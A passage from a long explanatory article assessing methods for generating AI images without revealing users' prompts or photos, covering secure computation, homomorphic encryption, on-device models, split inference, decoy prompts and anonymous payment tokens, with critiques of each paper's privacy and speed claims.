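| Stable Diffusion's denoising network, 5 steps | 81 seconds | 8,208 seconds |

The 534-second time applies when the servers exchange data within one machine. Over a simulated fast local network, generation took 910 seconds. The servers exchanged about 10 gigabytes to draw that one digit, so servers belonging to different companies in different cities would probably take much longer.

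Zhao and colleagues could time only Stable Diffusion's denoising network, because the complete set of models was too large for their software. The first step took more than two hours, but the next four added only about eight minutes, so much of the time seems to go to preparation. If later steps ran at the same rate as those four, 25 steps would take roughly three hours, not counting the text encoder and the image decoder. They used a single thread and no graphics processor, so a faster machine would help.

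The paper reports that CipherDM ran the multi-party part of the work 1.08 to 2.33 times as fast as the same digit models run directly on SPU, an existing framework for secure computation. The total time for a digit improved by 1.04 to 1.86 times. On Stable Diffusion's network the gain was about 8%, which is modest given that CipherDM gives up exact functions.

The polynomials also reduced image quality. Zhao and colleagues generated 10,000 images of digits with and without them and compared FID, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones, so lower is better. FID rose from 110 to 272 with the simplest type of network and from 79 to 252 with SiLU. The researchers write that the sample images show no obvious loss of quality, but they also found a lot of noise in some outputs. They ran this test without secret sharing because it would have been too slow, so the damage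 comes from the polynomials alone.

Small errors matter more in a diffusion model than in a model that gives its answer in one pass. Each step starts from the latent produced by the previous step, so errors that look negligible in one step can add up over 50. For example, CipherDM's version of SiLU gives 0.035 instead of 0 at an input of zero, and the network makes that kind of error many thousands of times per picture.

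### Who would run the three servers?

CipherDM protects the user as long as at most one of the three servers is curious. Li and colleagues note in their survey that any two servers can break the protection by colluding. Zhao and colleagues think it is easy to find a credible third-party regulator that can provide the computing power.

That may be true for a hospital network or a government project, but it is harder to imagine for a commercial image service. OpenAI would have to persuade two independent companies to run machines for each picture and give them shares of model weights that it guards closely. Any two of the three companies could combine their shares to reconstruct both the model and the prompt. The user would also have to trust that the three were independent, which she cannot check from her phone.

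Legal orders are another problem. The court in the New York Times case ordered OpenAI to preserve deleted chats, and a court with authority over all three companies could presumably order them to preserve their shares. If the servers deleted their shares after each picture, they would have no old shares to hand over, but the order could still cover future pictures.

Homomorphic encryption avoids the risk of collusion because a single server does the work and only the user has the key. This gives users a much simpler guarantee to rely on. The model's owner can also keep its weights unencrypted on its own machines. However, the method's estimated running time is 5.7 days.

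### Repairing the damage from approximation

*Secure Inference for Diffusion Models via Unconditional Scores* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts from the weakness visible in CipherDM's digits. Simple polynomials make secure generation faster but degrade the images, and it is still much slower than ordinary generation. The paper's method uses cruder polynomials and then corrects the result.

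Their correction relies on the score, which is the direction in which a small change would make a noisy latent more like a plausible image. The score is the network's noise prediction with its sign reversed and its size adjusted:

$$s(x_t) = -\,\frac{\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_t}}$$

Crude polynomials change the predicted noise, which pushes the latent in a slightly wrong direction at every step. Song and colleagues call this a shift in the conditional score (the score for a particular prompt).

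Diffusion models can usually also generate without a prompt. An unconditional run produces a plausible picture and reveals nothing about the user's prompt. Song and colleagues observe that this run needs no approximation, so its scores are accurate, and they use those scores to correct the approximate, prompt-driven run. They report that on several benchmarks this greatly reduces the loss of quality from crude approximations, in both the look of the pictures and their meaning.

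The idea is attractive because it tolerates errors in the polynomials, which allows the use of polynomials that need less computation, the main burden in secure generation. But an unconditional score contains no information about the prompt, such as a request for a hospital bed. It can therefore probably correct a distorted face more easily than it can restore a drip stand that the approximate run left out.

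The unconditional calculation also can't use the user's own latents unless it is encrypted too, because a late latent shows most of the picture. The method speeds up a process that was thousands of times too slow, so even a large improvement could leave it impractical for a service that people expect to answer within a minute.

### Larger models

Current services use far larger models than these experiments did. Text models are the best guide to what cryptography can handle at that size, because FLUX-style image models also use transformers. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviewed 62 systems published between 2022 and 2026. The largest model that any of these systems had run under standard cryptographic protection had 13 billion parameters, and that record had stopped rising. FLUX.2's text encoder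 alone has 24 billion parameters.

Das and colleagues also projected how today's methods would perform on a text model of about 70 billion parameters. One pass would take minutes to hours per token and move gigabytes of data, after a one-time setup that moves terabytes.

At those speeds, encrypted generation would be impractical for an image service that generates pictures token by token, as Google's and OpenAI's models seem to do or have done. A picture of 1,000 tokens would take nearly 17 hours at one minute per token. A diffusion transformer processes the whole picture at once but repeats the pass at every denoising step. It would probably need fewer passes, though each would require more computation than a pass for a single token.

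Published speed-ups are a poor basis for predicting when this will change. Das and colleagues found that readers could directly compare only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the 62 systems. The systems in every other pair differed in what they protected, which overheads they counted, or how much they had altered the model. Better cryptography contributed to the gains in 49 of the papers, but simpler models, faster hardware or a weak baseline always accounted for part of them. HE-Diffusion's 500-fold figure is an example of this problem.

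Researchers are making progress, however. Das and colleagues mention 2026 work that extends fully homomorphic encryption towards text models with 8 billion parameters, and other work that spreads long inputs across several graphics processors. Stable Diffusion 1.5's denoising network has fewer than 1 billion parameters. Somebody may well soon generate a complete, fully encrypted picture with a model of that age in a tolerable time, but few users would choose that model over a current service.

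### Dishonest servers

Most of these systems assume that the servers follow the protocol. If B sent 13 instead of 12 after the multiplication in the worked example, the product would come out as 36, and nothing in the basic method would reveal the error. A malicious server could corrupt a user's picture this way. In some protocols, it could also introduce chosen errors and learn something from whether the user accepts the result or tries again.

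A protocol can catch a cheating server because two servers hold each share and can check each other. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) designed *Mosformer*, a three-server system that stays secure if one server cheats. In their tests, it ran 3.4 to 5.3 times as fast as earlier systems with the same level of protection, and the models lost at most 2% of their performance.

Much of the gain comes from handling non-linear functions with lookup tables. A table of $1/x$ for every 32-bit number would need more than 4 billion entries, so Cheng and colleagues first scale the input into a narrow range, which reduces the table to fewer than 4,096 entries at the precision they use. For example, to find 1/13, the servers can divide 13 by 16 to get 0.8125, look up its inverse, about 1.231, and divide that by 16 to get 0.077. The servers do this on shares, so none of them learns the 13 or which entry they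 looked up.

This approach could suit image models particularly well, because it keeps the original functions and avoids the distortions that spoiled CipherDM's digits. But Cheng and colleagues tested it only on a basic transformer and on BERT and GPT-2, two text models from 2018 and 2019. They claim to match weaker protocols only in online time, which excludes the servers' earlier preparation. A system that withstands one cheating server also still fails if two collude.

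A cryptographic version of a current image service would have to encrypt the computations of the image model, the language model that expands the user's prompt, and the encoder that reads her uploaded photo. If the service searches the web for reference material, as ChatGPT's thinking mode can, its queries have to leave the encrypted computation in readable form. A search for hospital gowns would reveal to the search company, and probably to the operator, much of what the encryption was supposed to hide.

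## Can part of the work stay on the user's device?

If the user's phone generates the whole picture, the operator receives nothing and encryption is unnecessary. Phones can now do this with small models, but these follow complicated prompts less reliably than large models on servers do. Several research systems split the computation between the phone and servers, but most of them still give a server enough information to work out what the picture shows.

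### Generating the whole picture on a phone

The main obstacle on a phone is memory. In *SnapGen++*, Hu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared their own models with eleven existing ones on an iPhone 16 Pro Max. Ten of the eleven ran out of memory at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Much of the computation comes from attention, which compares every patch of the picture with every other patch. A picture of this size has 4,096 patches, so one attention layer makes nearly 17 million comparisons. Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at Snap, reduced this number in two ways. The middle layers merge patches in groups of four, leaving 1,024 patches and about a million comparisons. The outer layers compare each patch with a condensed version of the whole picture and, in full detail, only with nearby patches. With a few later additions, these changes cut the time per denoising step from 2 seconds to 0.36 seconds.

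The researchers then trained their models to imitate Qwen-Image, an open model with 20 billion parameters, and to generate a picture in four steps instead of 28. The table compares their models with two large open models on DPG-Bench, which tests how well pictures match long prompts, and GenEval, which checks objects and their number, colours and positions.

| Model | Parameters | Time per picture on the phone | DPG-Bench (out of 100) | GenEval (out of 1) |
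|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGen++ tiny | 0.3 billion | 1.2 seconds | 84.6 | 0.69 |
| SnapGen++ small | 0.4 billion | 1.8 seconds | 85.2 | 0.70 |
| SnapGen++ full, compressed | 1.6 billion | 6.7 seconds | 87.2 | 0.76 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | Out of memory | 83.8 | 0.66 |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | Not tested | 88.3 | 0.87 |

The times are for four-step versions of the models, but the scores are for 28-step versions. The small model would need at least ten seconds for 28 steps, and Hu and colleagues found that the four-step versions score slightly lower. Their timing breakdown also leaves out Gemma 3 4B, a language model that helps to encode the prompt, so a finished app might be slower. On a Samsung S23, the small model needs about 1.4 seconds per step, or nearly six seconds for a four-step picture.

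Hu and colleagues don't report their models' memory use, but the size of the weights gives a rough estimate. The small model would take about 0.8 GB at 16 bits per parameter, and the full model, compressed to an average of 4.3 bits, takes about 0.9 GB. Gemma would add roughly 2 GB, even at 4 bits.

The small model does well against FLUX.1-dev, which has 30 times as many parameters, and people who compared the two models' pictures also found them competitive. But Qwen-Image does much better on some parts of GenEval. It puts objects in the requested position 76% of the time, compared with 22% for the small model, and draws the right number of objects 89% of the time, compared with 64%. Someone who asks the small model for two nurses to the left of a hospital bed may need many attempts. Hu and colleagues did not test the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which are probably even better.

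*EdgeDiT* (2026) describes how removing redundant parts of a diffusion transformer made it 1.65 times as fast on phone chips. *ElasticDiT* (2026) presents a single model that can trade quality for speed, so a phone doesn't have to store several.

Laptops have more memory. According to Yao's *Towards Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for ControlNet*, generating a picture with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and ControlNet, an add-on that lets a sketch or outline guide the result, takes 7.5 GB of graphics memory. Many gaming laptops have that much. FLUX.1-dev's 12 billion parameters would take about 6 GB at 4 bits each, not counting its text encoders. FLUX.2 is harder to fit because its text encoder alone would need about 12 GB.

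A user who generates pictures locally also gives up features. Hu and colleagues tested only generating pictures from text, so their results do not show that a phone could put the woman's own face into the hospital portrait. She would also lose the language model that plans the picture and searches the web. Local generation hides the picture only from the image service. A photo library that backs up to the cloud will still upload it, and police can find it on a seized phone.

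### Apple's move to servers

Apple ran its image generator, Image Playground, on the user's device until 2026, when it moved the feature to servers. Crosley's guide for app developers, *ImageCreator Is Deprecated*, reports that Apple rebuilt Image Playground around more powerful models that can make photorealistic pictures. The new version has usage limits because the servers are expensive to run. Apple also withdrew the tool that let other apps generate pictures on the device without opening Image Playground, so an app that must keep images local now has to supply its own model.

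Apple still runs two language models on its devices, including one with 20 billion parameters that stays mostly in flash storage and loads only 1 to 4 billion at a time. Its image model runs on Private Cloud Compute, secured servers that Apple says never store user data or share it with anyone, including Apple. The company has more control over phone hardware than almost anyone and a strong commercial interest in privacy, so its decision to move image generation off the device suggests that local image quality was not good enough for its customers. AppleInsider's *Image Playground is finally decent, and it's about time* (2026) called the feature "once-limited" and found the new version worth using.

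### Dividing the denoising steps

*Hybrid SD* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) divides the denoising steps between a server and a phone. The server uses Stable Diffusion 1.4 to run the early steps, which determine what the picture contains. It then sends the partly finished latent to the phone, where a model about a quarter of the size fills in the details.

Image quality depends on how many of the 25 steps the server runs. Yan and colleagues measured FID (lower is better) over 30,000 prompts. The large model alone scored 12.22, and the small model alone scored 16.71. The score was 13.75 when the server ran ten steps and 15.39 when it ran five.

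The method saves the operator money. In a test with a faster, eight-step version of the model, the server ran four of the eight steps, which reduced its arithmetic from 15.8 trillion operations to 5.4 trillion, a 66% reduction. Generating an image took 1.65 seconds using both the server and an iPhone 15 Pro, compared with 1.73 seconds on the server alone.

Yan and colleagues also mention privacy as a motive and write that the method avoids uploading user data directly. This claim is doubtful because, in their estimate of network traffic, the server sends the embedding to the phone along with the latent. This suggests that the text encoder runs on the server, which would then also receive the prompt. Even if the phone ran the encoder, the server would need the embedding for its own steps, and an operator can generate similar pictures from an embedding.

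In this case the operator has the embedding, the latent and the larger model, so it can run the remaining steps itself and probably get almost the same picture as the user. It also runs the early steps, which matter most for privacy, since Wu and colleagues found that the first five of 25 steps can decide who appears in a picture.

Running the early steps on the phone would not solve this, because the server would receive a latent that already shows the layout and would still need the embedding. ObCLIP, a system by Wu and colleagues, also divides the steps but sends decoy prompts with the real one.

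The timings also weaken the case for splitting. The same iPhone could run all eight steps of the full Stable Diffusion 1.4 model in just under four seconds without sending anything to a server. A user who cares about privacy would probably wait the extra two seconds.

### Dividing each layer among several clouds

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PPIDM*, divide the work more finely. Their system spreads each layer of the denoising network over several cloud companies, which they assume do not collude. The standard set-up has four servers:

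1. The phone turns the prompt into an embedding and creates the starting noise.
2. At each large layer, the phone cuts the current features (the numbers the network is working on) into four blocks and sends one block to each server.
3. Each server runs the layer on its own block and returns the result.
4. The phone joins the four results, runs the smaller layers itself, and moves on to the next large layer.
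5. After 50 denoising steps, the phone decodes the final latent into a picture.

The servers run three types of layer. Convolutions calculate each number from its close neighbours, so the phone adds padding around each block to keep the edges accurate. Normalisation layers rescale the features using their average and spread. Each server calculates these only for its own block, which causes most of the small loss in quality. Attention layers, which connect the picture to the prompt, create the biggest privacy problem.

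In these attention layers, each position in the picture has a "query". The network compares it with a "key" for each of the prompt's 77 positions, and the match determines how much of that position's "value" to add. The network makes the keys and values by multiplying the embedding by fixed matrices. In one of the paper's formulas, the phone divides the queries, keys and values among the servers, but in the cost analysis it divides only the queries, so every server gets the complete keys and values.

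The reported data sizes confirm this. The largest attention upload to each server is 1.437 MB, almost exactly the sum of a quarter of the layer's queries (1.25 MB) and a full set of keys and values for the prompt (0.188 MB). An operator that knows the model's matrices can work backwards from the keys to the embedding. It may not need to, because the published algorithm lists the embedding among the inputs to each server's calculation.

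Wang and colleagues consider the embedding safe to send because it is hard to turn back into words, but any one of the four servers could, on its own, use it to generate similar pictures.

### What the 75% figure measures

Wang and colleagues report that four servers reduce the leakage of image information by 75%. They did not measure this by attacking the system. They assume that a picture's information is spread evenly over its blocks, so that a server with a quarter of the blocks has a quarter of the information:

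$$H_{\text{one server}} = \frac{H_{\text{image}}}{N}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of the amount of information, and $N$ is the number of servers. With four servers, each gets 25%, so the reported reduction is 75%. By the same formula, the reduction would be 50% with two servers and 87.5% with eight, whatever the picture showed.

Information is spread unevenly across real pictures. If the woman's face falls in one block, the server that receives it gets far more than a quarter of what she wants to hide. In the deeper layers, each feature also summarises a wide area of the picture, so a block contains information about its neighbours. Wang and colleagues add that a server is not told how the blocks fit together, but four blocks have only 24 possible arrangements, and a person could usually guess the right one at a glance.

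The blocks are also readable pieces of the picture's features, unlike the random shares that CipherDM gives its servers.

The other figures are more reliable. The servers do over 67% of the computation, and the images are very close to those from the undivided model. The PSNR, a measure of pixel-by-pixel similarity, was 36.9. That means a typical error of about 4 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, which few people would notice.

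However, the overhead is prohibitive. Wang and colleagues give a total of 52 seconds on a 5G connection, but that figure covers only one denoising step, and their upload time for convolutions is too low for the amount of data they report. Their data sizes imply that the phone uploads about 605 MB per step, which takes a minute at their assumed speed. Generating one picture with the default 50 steps would therefore take about 50 minutes and 30 GB of uploads.

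The design also looks poorly suited to newer models. In a FLUX-style transformer, each attention layer processes the prompt and the whole picture together, so if the phone split only the queries, each server would receive keys and values for the entire picture as well as the prompt.

### Can a server reverse the first layers?

In another kind of split, the phone runs the first few layers of a network and sends their output to a server. The hope is that nobody can reconstruct the input from that output. HE-Diffusion does this before its encrypted step.

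*Privacy-Diffusion* (Hsu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) aims to hide the prompt and image from the server, and the provider's customised model from the user, without homomorphic encryption. It relies on the claims that network layers are irreversible and that the noise predicted by a diffusion model follows a standard random distribution. The paper reports 19% extra running time, no loss of quality, and the same level of security as HE-Diffusion.

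HE-Diffusion is a weak standard for privacy because its server can probably recover most of the picture from the predicted noise and the published formula. The same attack should work on Privacy-Diffusion if its server also sees the predicted noise at every step.

Irreversibility also offers limited protection, because an attacker needs only a close guess at the original. A layer that replaces negative numbers with zero is irreversible because it turns both −3 and −5 into 0. Shrinking a photo to a thumbnail is irreversible too, but a friend can still recognise the face.

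Recent attacks on chat models show how good the guesses can be. Luo, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks*, studied systems in which volunteers pool their computers to run a model that none could run alone. Each volunteer's computer holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate values to the next. In Petals, a well-known example, the user's own computer holds less than 3% of the model.

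Luo and colleagues assumed a fairly weak attacker, a participant in the network that follows the rules and does not know the layers other participants hold. But it can send its own pictures through the system, learn how they relate to the intermediate values they produce, and apply what it learned to another user's request.

Luo and colleagues tested this on four families of models that accept text and images, including Gemma 3 and Llama 4 Scout. From the values in early layers, the attacker could reconstruct the uploaded picture in fine detail. In deeper layers much of the detail was gone, but the attacker could still produce a new picture with the same general content. They did not attack the text because an earlier study had recovered more than 95% of it under the same assumptions.

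These results are for chat models and may not carry over fully to denoising networks, whose early values are mostly noise. They apply more directly to the text encoder in a service like FLUX.2, because that encoder is itself a vision-language model. If a phone ran only the encoder's first few layers, the server could probably recover most of the prompt from their output. A commercial operator would also have an advantage over Luo and colleagues' attacker, because it normally knows the complete model.

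Adding noise on the phone could make such attacks harder, but it could also degrade the image. The best experiments on this trade-off for image models concern training.

### Training on the user's own photos

Some users want a model trained on their own pictures, such as an artist's drawings or family portraits. They usually upload the pictures to a company that trains the model. Yao studied how to avoid uploading the pictures, using ControlNet and Stable Diffusion 1.5. Training ControlNet takes nearly 24 GB of graphics memory, more than most people's computers have.

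Yao uses split learning, in which each user's device runs the first layers on the private pictures and a server trains the rest. Normally the server sends corrections back to the device after every batch, so each side spends much of its time waiting for the other. Yao removes this step by giving the device a ready-made encoder that needs no further training. The device needed 2.75 GB of memory. Its computing time in one training run fell from about 22 hours to 27 minutes, and the data sent fell from 559 GB to 187 GB.

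Yao then attacked the system by training a second network on public pictures to turn the transmitted values back into the "condition images" that guide ControlNet, such as outlines traced from a photo. With ordinary split learning and detailed outlines, the reconstructions scored 0.89 for structural similarity on photos of faces and 0.94 on general photos, where 1 is a perfect match. This leak is serious because an outline can be enough to identify a face or a room.

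Yao's defence has three parts:

- **More noise.** Diffusion training already adds noise to each picture, sometimes a lot and sometimes almost none. Yao skips the stages with the least noise, so the server never sees a nearly clean picture.
- **A scrambling function.** The device passes its values through a curve that makes them harder to reverse and adds a secret random offset.
- **Hidden prompts.** Only the layers on the device use the prompt. The server's layers receive zeros in its place.

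Yao judged that together they made the attack fail, and the reconstructed outlines look badly distorted. But similarity fell only to 0.70 for general photos, compared with 0.51 for faces, so some of the structure seems to survive.

The formal guarantee is also loose. Yao uses local differential privacy, which limits how much the transmitted data can depend on the private picture. This limit is called the privacy budget, and lower values are safer. Yao's is about 8, so apart from rare exceptions, one picture could be up to $e^8$ (nearly 3,000) times as likely as another to produce the data the server sees.

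The secret offset may be easy to discover. The function is

$$y = |x| \cdot \frac{2}{1+e^{-x}} + \delta$$

where $x$ is the value to hide and $\delta$ is the offset, which stays the same throughout training. The first part is never negative and equals zero when $x$ is zero. The smallest $y$ that the server sees over thousands of pictures should therefore be very close to $\delta$, and the server could subtract it from everything else. This weakness follows from the formula, and an experiment would have to show how much it helps an attacker.

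Yao reports no loss of image quality, but the measured scores only partly support this. For models guided by detailed outlines, FID worsened from 11.6 with ordinary training to 16.8 with all the protections. For models guided by maps of the objects in a scene, it worsened only from 15.2 to 16.3. Every standard defence in Yao's comparison either failed to stop the attack or produced pictures that ignored the outline.

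Split training would help a group of artists or hospitals more than the woman with the portrait. She has perhaps a dozen photos of herself, but ControlNet typically learns from tens of thousands of pictures, so Yao's system pools many users' data. The server also keeps most of the trained model, and Yao cites earlier work that extracted training pictures from diffusion models. The woman's photos could therefore leak from the finished model even if nobody could reconstruct them during training.

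## Can users disguise the prompt or hide the account?

An ordinary image service has to read a prompt to generate an image from it, but the prompt doesn't have to be exactly what the user typed or be linked to her account. Researchers have tried rewording prompts and mixing them with decoys, and one small app lets paying customers generate images without revealing which customer made the request.

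### Rewording the prompt

Lepipas and colleagues, whose classifiers could usually pick out a prompt's author from a list of 100 people, also tested software meant to hide the author by rewriting each prompt before it leaves the user's device. The operator would still see a request for a picture of a young woman in a hospital bed, and if the woman is logged in, it would know who she is. Rewording therefore mainly helps people who share prompts or pictures under a false name, or who have already hidden their account.

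The researchers used three language models to rewrite the prompts. Pegasus is built for paraphrasing. Llama 3 and Mistral are general chat models, tested in small versions with 8 and 7 billion parameters. The researchers asked the chat models to rephrase each prompt, keep its meaning and hide who wrote it. With Pegasus they could also raise the "temperature", which makes a model choose unlikely words more often.

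They then ran two versions of their text attack on the reworded prompts. The static attacker trained only on each author's original prompts. The adaptive attacker also put its training examples through the same rewording software and trained on the results. This second version is more realistic, because all three rewording models are public and an operator could run them on its old logs.

| Rewording | Static attacker, right within five guesses | Adaptive attacker, right within five guesses | Similarity of reworded prompt to original (1 is identical) |
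|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1 |
| Mistral | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Pegasus, temperature 3 | 0.50 or lower | Below 0.60 | 0.67 |

Random guessing would score 0.05. Against an attacker who knows about the defence, paraphrasing with Mistral barely helps, and with Llama 3 the attacker still ranks the author among the top five names in most cases. Lepipas and colleagues think Mistral protects less because it keeps more of the meaning, which fits their finding that people are recognisable mainly by what they ask for.

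Raising Pegasus's temperature is a form of word-level differential privacy, the same kind of limit that Yao placed on training pictures. Lepipas and colleagues set the privacy budget for each word to one divided by the temperature, or 0.33 at a temperature of 3. Budgets add up over a text, so a 20-word prompt would have a total budget of about 6.7. That guarantee is weak, not much tighter than Yao's budget of about 8. But it describes a worst case, and the attack results are a better guide to real protection.

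Rewording the prompts made the pictures match the originals much less well. Lepipas and colleagues reworded 100 prompts by ten authors, made five pictures from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1, and scored how well the pictures matched the original prompts, treating 0.26 as a good match. About 55% of the model's pictures reach that score with unaltered prompts, but only a small share did after any of the rewordings tested, including Pegasus without extra noise.

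In one of their examples, the original prompt asked for a "samurai mecha" (a giant robot) on the box art of the game Ghost of Tsushima. At a temperature of 3, Pegasus cut the prompt to its first two words, and the picture lost the samurai's head. At higher temperatures the text became nonsense. Llama 3 instead produced a long sentence about traditional attire and futuristic machinery, which the user had not mentioned.

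A current language model would probably paraphrase better, and a current image model would follow the paraphrase more closely, but keeping the user's subject would still conflict with hiding it. Lepipas and colleagues ran the authorship attack only on the reworded text and assumed that the pictures would also become harder to attribute.

### Why one decoy is not enough

Another option is for the phone to send a false prompt with only the sensitive words changed, let the server start the picture, and then finish it using the real prompt. Wu and colleagues tested this idea in the SDXL experiment that switched partway through from a prompt for an elderly woman to one for a young woman, and the later steps could not correct the picture. The real prompt had to govern more than 80% of the 25 steps, so a server that received only the false prompt could run at most four, and the phone would have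 to run at least 21.

Letting the phone run the early steps does not work well either. Wu and colleagues compared both orders, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the large model and a compressed version of it as the small one. When the large model ran 40% of the steps or fewer, the pictures were better if it ran the first ones. So a large model is most useful in the same steps in which a server most needs the real prompt.

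### Hiding the real prompt among decoys

Wu and colleagues presented their solution, ObCLIP, at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. The server receives the real prompt, but as one of a candidate set, a group of similar prompts that differ only in sensitive details. For the prompt "portrait of a young woman in a hospital bed", it works like this:

1. A small language model on the phone finds the sensitive attributes, which here are age and gender.
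2. The phone writes out every combination of their possible values. Two genders and three age bands (young, middle-aged and old) give six prompts, from "young woman" to "old man", all in a hospital bed.
3. The server gives all six the same starting noise and runs the first ten of 25 denoising steps on each.
4. The server sends back six unfinished latents. The phone keeps the one for the young woman and discards the rest.
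5. The phone runs the other 15 steps with a small model and the real prompt, then decodes the picture.

The phone has to download all six latents because asking for only one would reveal which prompt was real. Each latent is about 32 kilobytes for a 512 by 512 pixel picture, so downloading all six takes less than a tenth of a second over ordinary wifi.

The server does more computation because it works on six pictures instead of one. Wu and colleagues reduced this extra work with two shortcuts. First, the candidates have almost the same layout, so the server computes the network's attention pattern for one and reuses it for the others. Second, after the first few steps, much of the network's output changes little from one step to the next, so the server stores that output and skips some of the work. The times below are for a fine-tuned Stable Diffusion model on a single graphics card.

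| Method | Server time per request |
|---|---|
| Ordinary request, one picture | 1.12 seconds |
| Six complete pictures | 7.47 seconds |
| ObCLIP, ten steps on six candidates, no shortcuts | 2.90 seconds |
| ObCLIP, ten steps, stored results | 1.85 seconds |
| ObCLIP, ten steps, both shortcuts | 1.55 seconds |
| ObCLIP, five steps, both shortcuts | 0.98 seconds |

A request with decoys takes the operator's server 1.55 seconds, 38% longer than an ordinary request, though the server does about 80% more arithmetic. Hybrid SD, which splits the steps in the same way but without decoys, needs 0.55 seconds. The phone's share brings the decoy method's total to 2.08 seconds, but a phone would be slower, because Wu and colleagues ran that part on the data-centre graphics card too.

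ObCLIP's image quality fell between that of the large and small models. On 30,000 everyday prompts, its split between the two models had an FID of 15.65 (lower is better) with ten server steps and no shortcuts, compared with 13.86 for the large model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and 18.30 for the small one. Sharing attention between candidates sometimes visibly changes the image. When the server reused a woman's attention pattern to draw a man, the man had long hair.

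Each further attribute multiplies the number of candidates. Wu and colleagues used five values for ethnicity, so adding it turns six candidates into 30. They tested the quality of such pictures but did not report the server time. If the server time per candidate stayed about the same, 30 candidates would take nearly eight seconds, about seven times as long as an ordinary request.

A commercial service would also have to give its users a small model that can finish the images its large model starts. Wu and colleagues did this with SDXL and a faster, eight-step version of it, but they had to match the noise levels of the large and small models at the handover. Without that adjustment, the FID rose from 34 to 52. The method could plausibly work with FLUX-style models, but probably not with services that build images from tokens.

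### What the guarantee covers

Wu and colleagues prove that an honest-but-curious server cannot pick out the real prompt with a probability noticeably better than $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of candidates. With six candidates, that is about 17%. The reason is that if the woman had asked for an old man instead, her phone would have produced the same six prompts, so the set does not reveal which one she typed.

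This protects only the attributes that the phone varies, which in the experiments were age, gender and ethnicity. The server can read everything else, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. In the example, the hospital bed is probably the most sensitive part of the woman's prompt, and it appears in all six versions. The operator can also tell from the candidate set which kinds of attribute she mentioned.

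The phone could also vary the place, using an office, a beach and so on. But unlike age and gender, which have short lists of values, places, illnesses and political causes can't be listed completely. Even ten places, combined with age, gender and ethnicity, would give 300 candidates. If the list left out the place she had typed, the phone would have to send it openly or replace it with something less exact.

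Uploaded photos are also unprotected, a problem Wu and colleagues hope to solve in later work. Six versions of the text do not hide the woman's age or gender if the request includes a photo of her face.

### When the candidates are not equally likely

The $1/N$ figure also depends on the server having no information apart from the candidate set, a condition that Wu and colleagues state. A real operator has other information, including a general idea of what people ask for. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a particular candidate $p_i$ in the set $S$ is the real one:

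$$P(p_i \mid S) = \frac{P(p_i)}{\sum_{p_j \in S} P(p_j)}$$

$P(p_i)$ is how often users type that prompt. The set is equally likely whichever candidate is real, so its probability cancels out of the formula, leaving only the popularity of each prompt. Each candidate's probability of being real is $1/N$ only if all the candidates are equally popular.

Suppose the prompt is "portrait of a pregnant woman" and the phone adds "portrait of a pregnant man" as a decoy. If the operator's logs show a hypothetical 200 requests for portraits of pregnant women and two for pregnant men, the probability that the user asked for a woman is 200 out of 202, or 99%, so the decoy hides almost nothing.

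Age bands don't fix this. If 170 of the 200 requests were for young women, the operator could identify the exact prompt among six candidates with 84% confidence, compared with the 17% the theorem suggests. Most of the extra candidates, such as a pregnant old man, are so unlikely that the operator can ignore them, but the server still spends time drawing them.

The test prompts in ObCLIP contain a similar clue. Wu and colleagues wrote ten templates with blanks for age, ethnicity and gender. One describes a person in a leather jacket with a "five o'clock shadow" and laugh lines around "his eyes", so filling the gender blank with "female" does not produce a believable candidate. To fix this, the phone would have to change every pronoun and every detail that goes with the attribute, and that rewriting can change the picture.

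The hospital portrait gives weaker clues than a pregnancy, since men and women of all ages are hospitalized. But an operator that knows the account can also use the customer's earlier conversations. If she has mentioned her age or her husband, and she usually asks for pictures of herself, the operator might guess correctly before looking at the candidates.

### Repeated requests

A protection also has to work across a series of related requests. ObCLIP does quite well in one respect, because the phone always sends every value of an attribute. The sets for ten requests therefore all contain the same values, and the operator cannot rule any out by comparing them.

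That would change if the phone saved money by sending fewer decoys. If it sent the real ethnicity with one of the four others, chosen at random each time, a decoy from the first request would have only a one-in-16 chance of appearing in both the second and the third. After three requests, the operator would have a 94% chance of finding only one ethnicity common to all three, and that would be the real one. Wu and colleagues suggest selecting candidates at random to reduce the cost, but any such scheme would need to keep its decoys consistent across related requests.

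Even with complete sets, clues in the readable words accumulate across requests. For example, five requests about the same person might each include a detail, such as a type of dress or hairstyle, that is twice as common in prompts about women. One such detail gives odds of only 2 to 1 that the person is a woman, but five independent ones give odds of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 32 to 1, a probability of 97%.

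A malicious server could learn more by corrupting the latent for one candidate and waiting to see whether the user tries again. If she does, that candidate was probably the real one. The theorem does not cover this attack because it assumes an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol.

### Using a service without showing the account

If the operator can read most of a prompt, a user may prefer to hide that it came from her. But a paid service has to check that she has paid, which normally means recognising her account.

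Draw Things, an app that runs image models on Apple devices, added a paid cloud service in 2025 for pictures that are too demanding for a phone. In the normal set-up, the app first asks the company's login server, which knows who the customer is, to approve a request. The app then sends the approved request to the company's graphics servers. The login and graphics servers handle the same approval, so anyone with access to both could match customers to pictures.

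The company adopted Privacy Pass to separate the two. This method lets a customer prove her right to use a service without identifying herself. She logs in once to collect digital tokens and later spends them without logging in. The method has to stop the server from linking a spent token to the customer who collected it.

Draw Things modelled its system on that of Kagi, a paid search engine. Kagi's system uses a calculation like this simplified example, in which the server's secret number is 3 and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

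| Step | What happens | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise | The app turns a random serial number into 4, then disguises it with a random number, 5 | $4^5 = 1{,}024$, remainder 12 |
| Issue | The customer logs in and sends 12. The server applies its secret number and deducts one token from her allowance | $12^3 = 1{,}728$, remainder 3 |
| Remove the disguise | The app applies 9, which undoes the 5 | $3^9 = 19{,}683$, remainder 18 |
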